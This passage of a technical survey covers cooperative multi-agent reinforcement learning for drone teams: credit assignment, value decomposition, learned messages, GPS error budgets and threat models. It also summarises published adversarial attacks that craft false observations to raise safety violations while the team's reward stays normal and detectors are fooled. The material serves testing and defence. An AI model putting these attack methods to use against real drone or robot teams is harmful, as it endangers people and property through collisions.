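Q(s, a) is the estimated team return for the actions taken, a₋ᵢ stands for the teammates' actions, and b runs through drone i's alternatives. πᵢ(b | hᵢ) is the probability that drone i would have chosen b, given its history hᵢ. For the flight above, the calculation gives:

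| Drone | Action taken | Average over its own alternatives | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advance | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| 2 | Turn left | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

Drone 2 now gets no credit. A drone can even be penalized when the team succeeds. If turning right would have raised the team's score to 12, drone 2's baseline would be 11 and its advantage −1.

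COMA resembles the difference reward described earlier, but it compares a drone's possible actions instead of removing the drone, and it takes the values of those actions from the critic, so it doesn't need to simulate the flight again. However, it depends on the critic's estimates for actions the drone didn't take. If the critic wrongly values a right turn at 4, drone 2's baseline falls to 7 and its useless left turn gets an advantage of 3. The sum over alternatives also suits a short list of actions better than continuous velocity commands, where an algorithm would have to approximate the sum by sampling.

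### A team value built from individual values

VDN (value decomposition networks, 2017) takes another approach to credit. Each drone has its own value Qᵢ, and training fits their sum to the team's return:

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N

In the exit example, the sum can fit the scores only if drone 1's value for advancing is 10 higher than its value for waiting, and drone 2's two turns have equal values. This assigns credit correctly without a separate baseline. In flight, each drone chooses the action with the highest individual value, as Lee and colleagues describe for methods of this family, and does not use the sum.

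A plain sum cannot represent a situation in which one drone's contribution depends on another's. QMIX (2018) replaces it with a small mixing network whose weights depend on the full state of the team. It requires that the team value never fall when an individual value rises:

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every drone i

QMIX keeps the weights of its mixing network non-negative, so the team value never falls when one drone's own value rises. The drones can therefore act separately after training. If every drone picks the action with its own highest value, the combination also has the highest team value, so no computer has to search through the joint actions.

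The same condition makes some tasks impossible to represent. Suppose two drones must choose between a short gap and a long detour, and must stay together to remain in contact:

| | Drone 2 takes the gap | Drone 2 takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 takes the gap | 8 | −12 |
| Drone 1 takes the detour | −12 | 0 |

Early in training, each drone takes the gap 20% of the time, without observing the other's choice. A drone that takes the gap scores 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (−12) = −8 on average, while one that takes the detour scores 0.2 × (−12) + 0.8 × 0 = −2.4. VDN therefore learns to prefer the detour. QMIX can fit the table more closely than VDN, but it requires a drone that ranks the detour above the gap to do so whatever its teammate chooses. Under this constraint, the least-squares fit values the shared trip through the gap at about −9.8 instead of 8, so both drones take the detour and score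 0.

A central critic can represent all four scores correctly, but a team trained with MAPPO from the same starting point could still settle on the detour, because the gap becomes the better choice for one drone only when the other takes it more than 37.5% of the time. More exploration, or stored examples of joint success like those Su and Aouf use, would address the cause more directly.

VDN and QMIX also need a manageable list of actions to compare. In Nguyen and colleagues' task, a drone can move up to three grid cells per step, which gives 63 options. If the drones used continuous velocities, the designer would first have to divide those velocities into a limited set of commands.

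### Messages and attention over neighbours

All the methods described so far can produce drones that fly without communicating with each other. Learned communication adds a message to the policy's input, and training determines what the message contains.

Suppose drone 2 sends a single number m = wx, where x is the distance to an obstacle and w is an adjustable weight. Drone 1 uses m to choose its action. In the simulator both networks form one chain of calculations, so the algorithm can trace drone 1's error back through the message to drone 2's weight:

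∂L₁/∂w = (∂L₁/∂m) × (∂m/∂w)

L₁ is drone 1's training loss, which falls as its behaviour improves. If the loss falls by 3 for each unit increase in m, and x is 2, the slope with respect to w is −3 × 2 = −6. With a learning rate of 0.01, w rises by 0.06. This update changes drone 2's message in a way that reduces drone 1's loss. The calculation requires messages to be continuous numbers. If they are chosen from a few fixed symbols, there is no slope to follow, and the usual alternative is to treat sending a symbol as another action that earns reward.

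Nobody assigns a meaning to the number, so an engineer cannot easily check it, and a drone from a different training run will probably misread it. The simulated link also delivers every message instantly and perfectly unless the designer adds delay and loss.

Attention deals with a related difficulty: the number of neighbours in radio range changes during the flight, but an ordinary network needs an input of fixed size. One solution is to use only a fixed number of the nearest neighbours. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, instead calculate a weighted average over all the neighbours in range:

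sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ)/Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ W eᵢⱼ

The query qᵢ and key kⱼ are short lists of numbers that the network computes from each robot's own laser readings and motion, and d is their length. Their product gives a score sᵢⱼ, which the second line turns into a weight. A robot out of range gets a weight of zero. The term eᵢⱼ is the neighbour's relative position and heading, and W is a learned matrix. The result, zᵢ, goes into the policy. If two neighbours have scores of 1 and 0 and the robot itself has a score of 0, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

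The result has the same length for any number of neighbours, but averaging can erase information. If two neighbours have the same heading and equal weights, and one is 2 m to the left and the other 2 m to the right, their positions cancel out. A single attention calculation of this kind then gives zero, as it would with no neighbours. The robot's laser scanner may still detect them, and using several calculations with different weights would make an exact cancellation less likely.

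In flight, this design needs each neighbour's position in a common coordinate system and the key that neighbour's network computes. Xiao and colleagues also use attention in the central critic, which is needed only for training.

The experiments used simulated ground robots. When robots had to come within 1 m of their goals, replacing the policy's attention with a simpler network reduced the success rate from 99% to 82%. The paper doesn't say whether the simpler network still received the neighbours' positions, so the drop could come from losing that information, losing attention, or both.

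### How the methods compare in recent tests

Recent comparisons cover small teams and use different tasks, so the percentages are comparable only within each group of rows. All of these results come from simulation:

| Test | Team | Method | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 4 drones | Independent Q-learning | 25.6% | Not reported |
| | | QMIX | 96.1% | Not reported |
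| | | MAPPO | 100% | Not reported |
| Su and Aouf, training maze | 2 drones | MAPPO | 55% | 20% |
| | | MASAC | 50% | 40% |
| Su and Aouf, unseen maze | 2 drones | MAPPO | 30% | 35% |
| | | MASAC | 45% | 40% |
| Hickling and colleagues | 2 drones | MASAC with a shared map | 90.3% | Not reported separately |
| | | A* planner | 55.0% | Not reported separately |
| Xiao and colleagues, 1 m goal | Ground robots, number not stated | MASAC | 78% | 8% |
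| | | MATD3 | 72% | 18% |
| | | MADDPG | 12% | 75% |

The evidence is strongest for the gap between independent Q-learning and QMIX, since both learn action values but only QMIX trains the agents as a team. The choice between QMIX and MAPPO is less clear. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call QMIX one of the best-performing multi-agent methods, but MAPPO did better in both of the drone tests that compared them. In *Two-Layer Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Joint Beamforming and Trajectory Optimization for Multi-UAV Downlink Communications*, MAPPO's total data rate was about 6% higher than QMIX's, but that experiment measured communication rather than safe arrival.

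MAPPO's 100% success rate is also weak evidence of safety. Nguyen and colleagues penalise two drones for occupying the same grid cell but let the flight continue, so a drone can collide and still count as successful. Each drone's observation also leaves out its teammates' positions. The routes were probably short, because MAPPO needed only 8.7 steps, while routes between random points across the whole grid would take at least 25 on average at top speed. The success rate also counts individual drones, so if failures were independent, QMIX's 96.1% would mean that all four drones arrived in about 85% of flights.

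Twenty flights per method are too few to rank MAPPO and MASAC in Su and Aouf's mazes. Hickling and colleagues compared a learned controller with a planner, so their result doesn't show whether MASAC is better than another learning algorithm. The planner also worked from delayed and noisy maps and treated the other drone as an obstacle.

MADDPG's poor result among the ground robots fits its known tendency to exploit errors in the critic. MATD3, a variant with two critics and other stabilising changes, succeeded six times as often. *Learning to Lead Themselves* reproduces older MADDPG figures in which the collision measure rises from 0.209 with three agents to 1.366 with six. Part of that increase comes from the number of pairs that could collide, which rises from 3 to 15.

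Xiao and colleagues report 99% success and no collisions for their complete system, but it includes a safety filter that replaces any command whose predicted path is too close to an obstacle. Without the filter, the system succeeded in 68% of trials and collided in 31%, which is worse than plain MASAC on both measures. The other algorithms flew without a filter, so the comparison doesn't show that attention made the robots safer. With the filter, teams of five to eight robots still had no collisions, but success fell from 88% to 68% because more of them ran out of time. Robots that had arrived blocked the way to the remaining goals.

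For a small team of identical drones, a reasonable starting point is to train a shared policy with MAPPO, which uses a central critic, and compare it with IPPO as the baseline. This setup doesn't require a radio link between the drones in flight. Messages or attention are worth adding when the drones need information their own sensors cannot provide and a link will be available where they fly.

### What each option requires during flight

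Every option needs sensors and aircraft that behave much as they did in training. The further requirements are:

| Option | What must be true during flight |
|---|---|
| Independent learners | Teammates behave much as they did at the end of training; no link is needed |
| Shared policy | All drones carry the same weights, format their observations in the same way and respond similarly to commands |
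| MADDPG, MAPPO, MASAC or COMA | Each drone's own observation contains enough to act safely without the critic; any outside data in that observation arrives on time |
| VDN or QMIX | Each drone can rank its available actions from its own observation, and the highest individual values still make a good joint action |
| Learned messages | Senders and receivers come from the same training run, and messages arrive with no more delay or loss than in training |
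| Attention over neighbours | Nearby drones send correct positions and keys in time, and all of them use the same coordinate system |

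## Listing what sharing exposes and setting the limits of the tests

Any of these requirements can fail in flight, and training can go wrong before the first take-off. An error or an attacker can enter the system in four places: the drones' observations, the messages between them, the team members themselves and the training process. A drone flying alone has some of the same weaknesses, so the table separates what it would suffer from what the team adds:

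| Entry point | What one drone alone would suffer | What the team adds |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | It misjudges its position or an obstacle, and strays or crashes | Teammates react to its wrong movements, and drones with a shared policy repeat its mistake if they receive the same input |
| Messages | It may lose contact with its operator, but its policy uses no teammate's data | One wrong or missing message can change the action of every drone that relies on it |
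| Team members | A broken motor or a captured controller ends its own mission | The others must avoid it, and may wait for it or follow it |
| Training | One bad policy flies one aircraft | A shared policy carries the same defect into every aircraft |

Each entry point is open to accidents as well as attacks. A drone's estimated position can be wrong by 40 m because a satellite signal bounced off a building or because of spoofing, which means feeding the receiver a counterfeit signal. Drones can learn bad behaviour from a mistake in the reward or from training poisoning, which may also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger.

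Accidental faults and deliberate attacks need different tests. An engineer can estimate how often a fault occurs and draw test cases at that rate. An attacker picks the moment and direction that do the most harm, so past frequency is a poor guide to attacks. In the earlier sum of 200 sensor readings, shifts chosen by an attacker moved the total about 14 times as far as random errors of the same size.

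### How one error reaches several drones

The simplest route is the shared policy. Suppose a policy fails on 5% of the inputs it meets. The table compares four drones whose policies fail independently with four drones that share one policy and receive the same input:

| | Independent policies | Shared policy, same input |
|---|---|---|
| All four fail together | About 6 times in a million | 5% |
| At least one fails | 18.5% | 5% |
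| Average number of failures | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Sharing makes the drones fail together here, without raising the average number of failures. This is bad for collision avoidance because a working drone can often get out of the way of a failed one. Both columns are extremes, however, since drones in different places seldom receive identical inputs, and separate policies trained in the same simulator probably have some of the same gaps. A tester can find out where a real team falls between the two by counting how often its drones fail at the same time.

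Errors also spread through position reports. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a drone with standard Remote ID to broadcast identifying data by radio, including its position, from takeoff to shutdown. The Federal Aviation Administration's *RemoteID Final Rule* (2021) eliminated a requirement to send the data over a network as well.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) simulates delivery drones that use such broadcasts to stay apart. The drones follow fixed routes, and a shared policy decides only whether each one speeds up, slows down or holds its speed. Each drone's observation has six numbers about itself and six about each of up to five neighbours. The drone's own position comes from its GPS receiver, and each neighbour's position comes from that neighbour's receiver.

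An error in one receiver therefore enters the observations of every drone nearby. Suppose drones A and B are 150 m apart, and A's receiver reports a position 60 m farther from B than A really is. Both drones then calculate a gap of 210 m, and neither has a reason to slow down. A digital signature on the broadcast would not help, since A is sending exactly what its receiver reports. The errors that endanger separation are those that differ between neighbours. If interference shifted both receivers by 60 m in the same direction, the calculated gap would still be correct, although both drones would be off their routes.

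A drone can be harmed even when its own data are correct. In the simulation by Zongo and colleagues, drones cruise at 20 m/s and enter a route at least 30 seconds apart, so the closest follower is 600 m behind. If a false observation makes the leader slow to its minimum of 7.5 m/s, the follower gains 12.5 m every second and would be within 100 m after about 40 seconds. If the follower brakes in time, the drone behind it has the same problem.

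Unaffected agents can also react in ways that limit the damage. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this "cooperative resistance". They prove that when a team is at the edge of its safety limit, a response exists that roughly cancels a small increase in danger, provided the unaffected agents' actions can influence that danger. The proof covers only small deviations and doesn't show that a trained policy will choose that response. Their upper bound on the harm grows with the square of the number of compromised agents.

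### Which weaknesses come from learning

False position data can also mislead swarms that follow hand-written rules. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (Yeke, Pant and colleagues, 2025) presents Raven, a tool that searches for false position data with a particular effect, such as herding robots in a chosen direction. The effect is written as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Raven then runs a randomised search for ways to produce the effect with as few false reports and as little displacement as possible. To avoid detection, the false data must stay within normal sensor noise and form a plausible path.

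Yeke and colleagues tested two collision-avoidance algorithms, ORCA and GLAS, in a numerical simulator, in a more realistic simulator and on small Crazyflie drones. ORCA is a hand-written velocity-obstacle method, and GLAS is a planner learned from examples. The researchers found five design flaws in the algorithms and showed that a single false data injection could push robots off course or cause a collision.

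ORCA's design suggests how this can happen without a neural network. When two robots, A and B, approach each other, each makes half of the manoeuvre needed to avoid a collision and relies on the other to make the rest. If B has a false position for A, A may make its half while B makes none.

Drone fleets that don't use learning are already vulnerable to false positions and misplaced reliance on teammates. Their drones can also fail in identical ways, because any fleet running the same autopilot software shares its bugs. Learning adds a policy that small, patterned changes to its input can disrupt, a training process that someone can tamper with, and, in some designs, messages whose meaning nobody has defined. It also makes repair harder, because an engineer can read and correct a faulty rule in ORCA, but a faulty network usually needs more training and then the whole set of tests again.

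Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on whether sharing a policy makes a team more vulnerable, in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams on 18 simulated tasks, six with quadrotor swarms and the rest with robot hands, traffic signals and power grids. They used MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different policies, and changed one training setting at a time. They then tested each team against 13 kinds of disturbance to its observations, its actions or the environment. With five repetitions, this came to 82,620 experiments.

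The study measures robustness as the reward a team earns while a disturbance continues. It measures resilience as the reward the team earns afterwards, in a new trial that starts from the state the disturbance produced and runs without further disturbance. A team whose drones keep apart during a GPS error but cannot get back to their routes afterwards is robust but not resilient.

Parameter sharing often reduced both measures, as well as performance in undisturbed trials. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning separate roles, which matters for traffic junctions and power-grid nodes, and to greater exposure when a disturbance affects other agents. They still recommend sharing when the agents are alike, since a further analysis found it beneficial in that case.

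This supports a shared policy for a team of identical drones, but it doesn't show how dangerous joint failure is. Robustness here means total reward under disturbance, so a team that performed poorly from the start also counts as less robust. The average reward can also be the same whether four drones fail at once or on separate flights.

Teams that did well without disturbance also tended to do well under mild disturbance, so a mild test mostly repeats the ordinary results. This relation weakened as the disturbance grew. Robustness also carried over poorly between disturbances to observations, actions and the environment, and between a strong disturbance to one agent and a slight disturbance to all of them. A team that passes a test with noise on every drone's sensors therefore still needs a test with a large error on one drone.

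Li and colleagues also found that using the best ordinary settings for each task raised undisturbed performance by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. Setting a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy helped consistently, as did saving the version of the policy with the best combined scores instead of the last one. The gains are probably overstated, since the search for the best settings used the same measures. Still, these changes are easy enough to try before any special robust training.

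### Writing the threat model

A threat model sets out what an adversary can do, so that a test has definite limits. It should cover at least the adversary's knowledge, the number of agents it reaches, its perturbation budget, its timing and its goal. Two recent studies of false observations make quite different choices:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Zongo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The state of the whole team, its policies and its critics | The true traffic situation and the critic of a policy trained without disturbance |
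| Agents reached | A random subset, for example one to three of six | Every drone, including what it receives about its neighbours |
| Budget | A fixed shift per input number, 0.06 in one task | 60 m in each horizontal direction, 2 m/s in speed and 5° in heading |
| Timing | Every step | Each step separately, with probability R |
| Goal | More safety violations with no loss of reward | The observation with the lowest estimated value |

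Giving the adversary full knowledge of the policy makes the test stricter, though it may seem unrealistic. If a team withstands an adversary that knows its weights, one that has to guess them will probably do less damage. A failed test is harder to interpret, because it shows that a harmful input exists but not that anyone could find or deliver it.

The budget needs physical units, because a pilot can't interpret a shift of 0.06 without knowing the scale of the input. If the input runs from 0 to 1 over a range of 500 m, the shift is 30 m, and over 5 km it is 300 m.

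Zongo and colleagues model false observations as independent from one step to the next. With R = 0.35 and one step per second, a run of false observations lasts about 1.5 seconds on average, and the chance that every observation in a given ten-second period is false is about 3 in 100,000. The policy therefore gets frequent correct readings.

A real attack is more likely to be continuous and produce a smooth, believable path. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the advantage of their robust policy to shrink as attacks become more persistent. The same value of R can also describe very different risks. If R is 0.2, one reading in five might be false on every flight, or every reading might be false on one flight in five.

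Accidental errors can persist too. *Statistical Analysis of GNSS Multipath Errors in Urban Canyons* (Peretic, Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that stopped in traffic in Columbus, Ohio, while its receiver stayed locked on to a reflected satellite signal. For much of the stop, the measured distance to that satellite was wrong by roughly 75 m. A drone hovering between buildings might experience the same error.

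### Basing the budget on measured errors

Published measurements give a starting point for the size of position errors. Gutierrez, Gilabert and colleagues, in *Multipath Mitigation via Clustering for Position Estimation Refinement in Urban Environments*, drove a receiver through Columbus eight times and calculated its position from the raw satellite signals. They then used a model of the buildings to discard blocked satellites, and looked for a group of satellites that agreed with one another. *3D LiDAR Aided GNSS NLOS Mitigation in Urban Canyons* (2021) reports a larger average error in a different urban canyon, a street between tall buildings:

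| Measurement | Mean error | 95% of errors below | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, whole route | 11.8 m | 45.5 m | 206 m |
| Columbus, urban canyon section | 18.5 m | Not reported | 206 m |
| Columbus, whole route, with satellite selection | 2.1 m | 5.0 m | 58 m |
| Second urban canyon, ordinary receiver | 30.7 m | Not reported | Not reported |

Compared with these figures, the 60 m budget of Zongo and colleagues is large but plausible. They base it on Peretic and colleagues, who measured errors in the distance to single satellites. These are not interchangeable with position errors, which result from a further calculation. The budget also applies to each direction separately, which allows a diagonal shift of about 85 m.

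The Columbus data come from a car at street level. A drone above the rooftops would have a wider view of the sky and should have smaller errors, while one flying low between towers might not. The reference position was the receiver's own estimate, aided by motion sensors, so the errors are approximate. Selecting satellites took about six seconds per position, which is too slow for a drone that needs an update every second.

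The shape of the errors matters as well as their size. Peretic and colleagues found that distances measured from blocked satellites were usually too long, with a heavy tail of large errors that grew in deeper canyons. A test that adds symmetrical, bell-shaped noise to each position would miss both the bias and the heavy tail, even if it is meant to imitate only accidental errors.

The Remote ID rules require the reported position to be within 100 feet (30.5 m) of the true position with 95% probability, according to a copy on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US regulations. The raw Columbus positions would not meet this standard.

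Position reports that meet the accuracy requirement can still cause problems. Two errors of 100 feet in opposite directions can change the apparent gap between two drones by up to 200 feet (61 m). If a drone uses six positions, its own and five neighbours', and each has an independent 5% chance of being off by more than 100 feet, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of them will be.

There is less evidence on spoofing. Zongo and colleagues cite field studies from 2014 and 2022 for success rates of 5–40%. These rates measure how often attempts succeed, not the share of false readings in a flight, so they aren't direct estimates of R. The position shift from an attack also has no natural upper limit like the ones in the table. The 60 m budget covers attacks that resemble bad reception. A larger shift might be easier to detect, but only if the drone has something to check its position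 against.

A threat model for a team of eight delivery drones might therefore assume an adversary that knows the shared policy. The adversary can shift the reported positions of two drones by up to 60 m in each horizontal direction for 30 continuous seconds, starting at any moment. Its goal is to bring any two drones within 100 m of each other while all eight still arrive. A separate model for accidents would draw errors from measured data and let them persist, without choosing them to cause a particular outcome. A few flights with a 200 m error are also worth running to see how the team fails beyond the 60 m limit.

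### Measuring separation as well as reward

Reward is a poor alarm for this kind of failure. Zhu and colleagues attacked teams trained to keep a safety cost low, where the cost is a separate score that rises with each violation. The task used a simulated robot hand with six agents, and the attack altered the observations of three:

| Training algorithm | Reward, clean | Reward, attacked | Safety cost, clean | Safety cost, attacked |
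|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 537.6 | 66.1 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 626.6 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 634.9 | 7.2 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 552.4 | 26.9 | 46.8 |

The reward rose slightly in every row, by much less than it normally varies between trials, so an operator who watched only the reward would have noticed nothing. The safety cost rose by at least 70% each time. Random noise of the same size raised MACPO's safety cost almost as much, to 128.8, but left MAPPO-Lag's at zero, so MAPPO-Lag would have passed a test that used only random noise. None of these tasks involved drones, and the size of the effect may differ for them.

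A drone team's reward usually includes a penalty for close approaches, but the total reward can be the same for a flight with a near mid-air collision (NMAC) as for a flight without one. The reward that Zongo and colleagues use deducts 1.08 points for one second spent 100 m from another drone, which counts as an NMAC, and 0.04 points for one second at 300 m. A flight with a one-second NMAC therefore loses as many points as a flight that spends 27 seconds at a harmless 300 m.

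Counting NMACs separately removes this ambiguity, but the count stays at zero until a drone crosses the NMAC threshold. If false observations reduce the smallest gap in a flight from 300 m to 105 m, the number of NMACs doesn't change, even though nearly all the spare margin is gone. Zongo and colleagues therefore also record the minimum separation in each flight. Both measures must use the drones' true positions from the simulator, because the reported positions contain the errors being tested. The arrival rate should be reported too, since a team can also keep its distance by staying still.

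## Testing the team with false observations

Once the threat model is set, the tester has to find the most harmful false observations it allows. Trying them all is impractical because, if a policy receives 33 numbers, even testing only the highest and lowest permitted value of each means 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, combinations for a single time step. The published tests therefore use a guided search, and they differ mainly in what guides it.

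### Finding the worst action first

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) ran what they describe as the first such test on a cooperative team. They used QMIX to train five units in the video game StarCraft II to defeat five opponents. An adversary could alter one unit's observations.

A standard attack that only pushed that unit away from its preferred action hurt the team less than making the unit act at random. The team won 28.7% of its games under the attack and 3.4% when the unit acted at random. Many wrong actions are harmless, so the adversary needs to know which ones hurt the team. QMIX's own estimate of the team value is unreliable for this, because QMIX learns it assuming that every agent picks its best action.

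Lin and colleagues first trained a separate policy to control the attacked unit and minimize the team's discounted return. The other four units kept their trained policies, so the new policy could treat them as part of the environment. This policy gives a harmful action for each situation. The attack then searches for a change to the unit's observation that makes its original network choose that action. It repeatedly adjusts the pair of inputs that does most to raise the value of the harmful action and lower the values of the others.

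Some harmful actions are hard to induce with a false observation because the unit's network rates them far below its preferred action. Adding a penalty for this gap when training the harmful policy steers it towards harmful actions that a false observation can induce.

| How the unit acts | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy, true observations | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
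| Always the action it values least | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Under direct control of the harmful policy | 9.35 | 0% |
| Its own policy, false observations | 9.38 | 0% |

False observations did almost as much harm as taking over the unit's controls. (The paper's abstract gives a slightly different normal win rate, 98.9%.) Most of the damage comes from losing one useful unit out of five, since random actions alone made the team lose nearly every game. Choosing the actions carefully accounts for only the last 3.4 percentage points of the drop in win rate and about 1.7 points of the drop in reward. A drone test should also include a run with one drone flying at random, to separate the effect of the attack from the team's dependence on each member.

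Some inputs may also have changed by a large amount. The changes totaled 8.3 on average across 96 inputs, each ranging from −1 to 1. Spread evenly, that would be less than 0.09 per input, but the method concentrates the changes on a few inputs. Moving eight inputs by half their range would give about the same total. On a drone, a distance reading that jumps by half the sensor's range would be easy to notice.

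A drone team should not be expected to show the same fall to 0%. In the game, the misled unit walked away and hid, and its team lost the battle to an enemy that could exploit its absence. A drone that wanders off during cooperative navigation may only arrive late. Drone testers can still use the same method of choosing a harmful action first and then looking for an input that causes it.

### Searching with less knowledge

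The second step of that attack requires the unit's network weights. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) asked whether an adversary could do harm without knowing the policy, the actions or the reward. They try to make teammates disagree. For example, if two robots must catch a target together and false observations show it in a different place to each, both may act sensibly and still miss it.

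In their Misalign attack, the adversary can read and alter the observations. It trains a network f to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, and then searches for changes that make the prediction error as large as possible:

error = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖²

Here n is the number of agents, oᵢ is the observation of agent i, and o₋ᵢ contains the other agents' observations. The error is normally small when teammates observe related things, so a large error suggests that their observations are no longer consistent. Observations from as few as 1,000 time steps were enough to train the network.

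The adversary in the Hadamard attack can't read the observations. It shifts each input up or down by the maximum allowed amount, using a different pattern for each agent. For four agents with four inputs, the patterns could be (+ + + +), (+ − + −), (+ + − −) and (+ − − +). Any two of these have the same sign on exactly two inputs, so no two agents receive similar errors.

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 simulated tasks, mostly against teams trained with MAPPO. Ten tasks involved collecting food on a grid, six involved warehouse robots, and six came from StarCraft. In 6 of the 10 food tasks, at least one of the two attacks matched or outperformed an attack that used a learned imitation of the team's policy. In two StarCraft tasks, Misalign was nearly as effective as an attack designed with full knowledge of the policy.

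The warehouse tasks are the closest to drone navigation. Four robots fetch shelves, and each sees a square of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 cells around itself. Misalign worked better with wider views, which make it easier to predict one robot's observation from the others'. With the narrowest view, the Hadamard attack did slightly better, so giving the robots less information in common did not protect them.

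Some of the damage was delay. In a food task on an 8 × 8 grid where all the agents had to act together, Misalign lengthened the trials by 11% at a budget of 0.1, 104% at 0.2 and 227% at 0.5. The increase was still 227% at 0.75, probably because the trials hit their time limit. A drone flight twice as long could exhaust the battery, so a test should record flight time as well as arrivals.

Lee and colleagues also try to break coordination, but they hide parts of the observation instead of shifting them. For a drone team, that would be closer to losing track of a neighbour than to receiving a wrong position.

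### Choosing a different victim at each step

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents AdapAM, an attack that can target a different agent at each step. AdapAM trains a selection policy to pick one agent and a harmful action for it. The policy's reward rises as the team's reward falls.

Since the adversary doesn't have the agents' networks, it trains a stand-in for each of them. The stand-in learns to imitate the agent's recorded actions while a second network learns to tell the imitation from the original, and this competition makes the imitation more accurate. AdapAM then finds the smallest change to the observation that makes the stand-in choose the harmful action, and gives the altered observation to the real agent. The attack works only to the extent that the agent responds like its stand-in.

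Two of the eight test tasks involve navigation, with agents steering simulated particles to landmarks. In one of them, called spread, the results were:

| Attack | Agents altered | Team reward | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | −547 | 0 |
| Method of Lin and colleagues | One, always the same | −968 | 0.21 |
| Random changes | All | −1,057 | 0.32 |
| AdapAM | One, chosen at each step | −1,059 | 0.13 |

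AdapAM misled one agent at a time and did as much damage as random changes to all of them, though its changes were less than half as large. It was also harder to detect. A detector of abnormal actions scored 0.63 against AdapAM and 0.85 against the random changes, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. However, the particles have no flight dynamics, and Chen and colleagues do not report collisions separately, so readers cannot convert the lost reward into near misses.

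The attack is called black-box because it never uses the agents' weights. But while training the selection policy, the adversary controls the victims' actions and receives the full state and the team reward. A tester has this access in a simulator, but an outsider would need a good copy of the team or its simulator to get it.

Tests on actual drone tasks come mainly from work on defences. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) simulated spoofing and gradient-based attacks on drone navigation among moving obstacles. Zongo and colleagues corrupted the position broadcasts in their delivery simulation to train a more robust policy.

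### Allowing for teammates that compensate

Unlike the attacks described so far, which are designed to reduce the reward, the MinMax attack of Zhu and colleagues is designed to increase the safety cost. It also accounts for cooperative resistance from the unaffected agents.

Suppose false observations can make drone A do one of two things near drone B. The table gives the predicted safety cost of each:

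| | B holds its course | B makes its best correction |
|---|---|---|
| A turns sharply towards B | 10 | 2 |
| A drifts and pins B against a wall | 7 | 5 |

An attack that ignores B's response picks the sharp turn and achieves a cost of only 2 if B corrects well. MinMax compares the figures in the last column and picks the drift. In general form, it chooses

a\*_M = arg max over a_M of [min over v of Q(s, a_M, a_U + v)], with ‖vⱼ‖ ≤ ασⱼ

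M is the set of compromised agents, and U is the set of unaffected ones. Q is the critic's estimate of the future safety cost in state s. a_U contains the unaffected agents' normal actions, and v contains their corrections. The limit on each correction depends on σⱼ, the usual spread of agent j's actions, and on a setting α.

The algorithm finds the target actions by alternating between several small steps that adjust v to lower the predicted cost and one step that adjusts a_M to raise it. It then searches for false observations that bring the compromised agents' actions as close to these targets as the budget ε allows.

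MinMax chooses the actions of all compromised agents together because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, if two drones are 150 m apart and a false observation can move either of them 30 m towards the other, moving one leaves a gap of 120 m. Only moving both drones causes an NMAC, because it reduces the gap to 90 m.

The robot-hand results given earlier covered only MinMax with the safety-cost critic. A fuller comparison for the MAPPO-Lag team, again with three agents compromised, shows how much the aim of the search matters:

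| What the attack searches for | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 618.7 | 0.0 |
| Nothing (random noise) | 597.4 | 0.0 |
| The largest change in the agents' actions | 614.7 | 0.0 |
| The highest predicted safety cost | 623.5 | 18.6 |
| The highest predicted reward | 641.0 | 9.4 |
| MinMax with the safety-cost critic | 626.6 | 21.4 |
| MinMax with the reward critic | 653.1 | 12.9 |

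All four attacks that used a critic caused safety violations and left the reward above its normal level. With the reward critic, MinMax raised the reward by 34 points, while the harmless random noise lowered it by 21. A reward monitor would therefore be more likely to flag the noise than the attack.

Reward and safety cost can rise together because safety limits often prevent a team from taking actions that earn more reward. For example, a drone that cuts a corner arrives sooner but passes closer to its neighbour. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted safety cost with the observed one during operation, which could reveal an attack that monitoring the reward would miss.

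Accounting for the teammates' response makes the attack modestly more damaging. Across four training algorithms and three numbers of compromised agents, MinMax did between 1.3 and 9.6 points more damage than the simpler search for the highest predicted cost, though the 95% confidence interval included zero in 4 of the 12 comparisons. Most of the damage therefore came from access to a critic.

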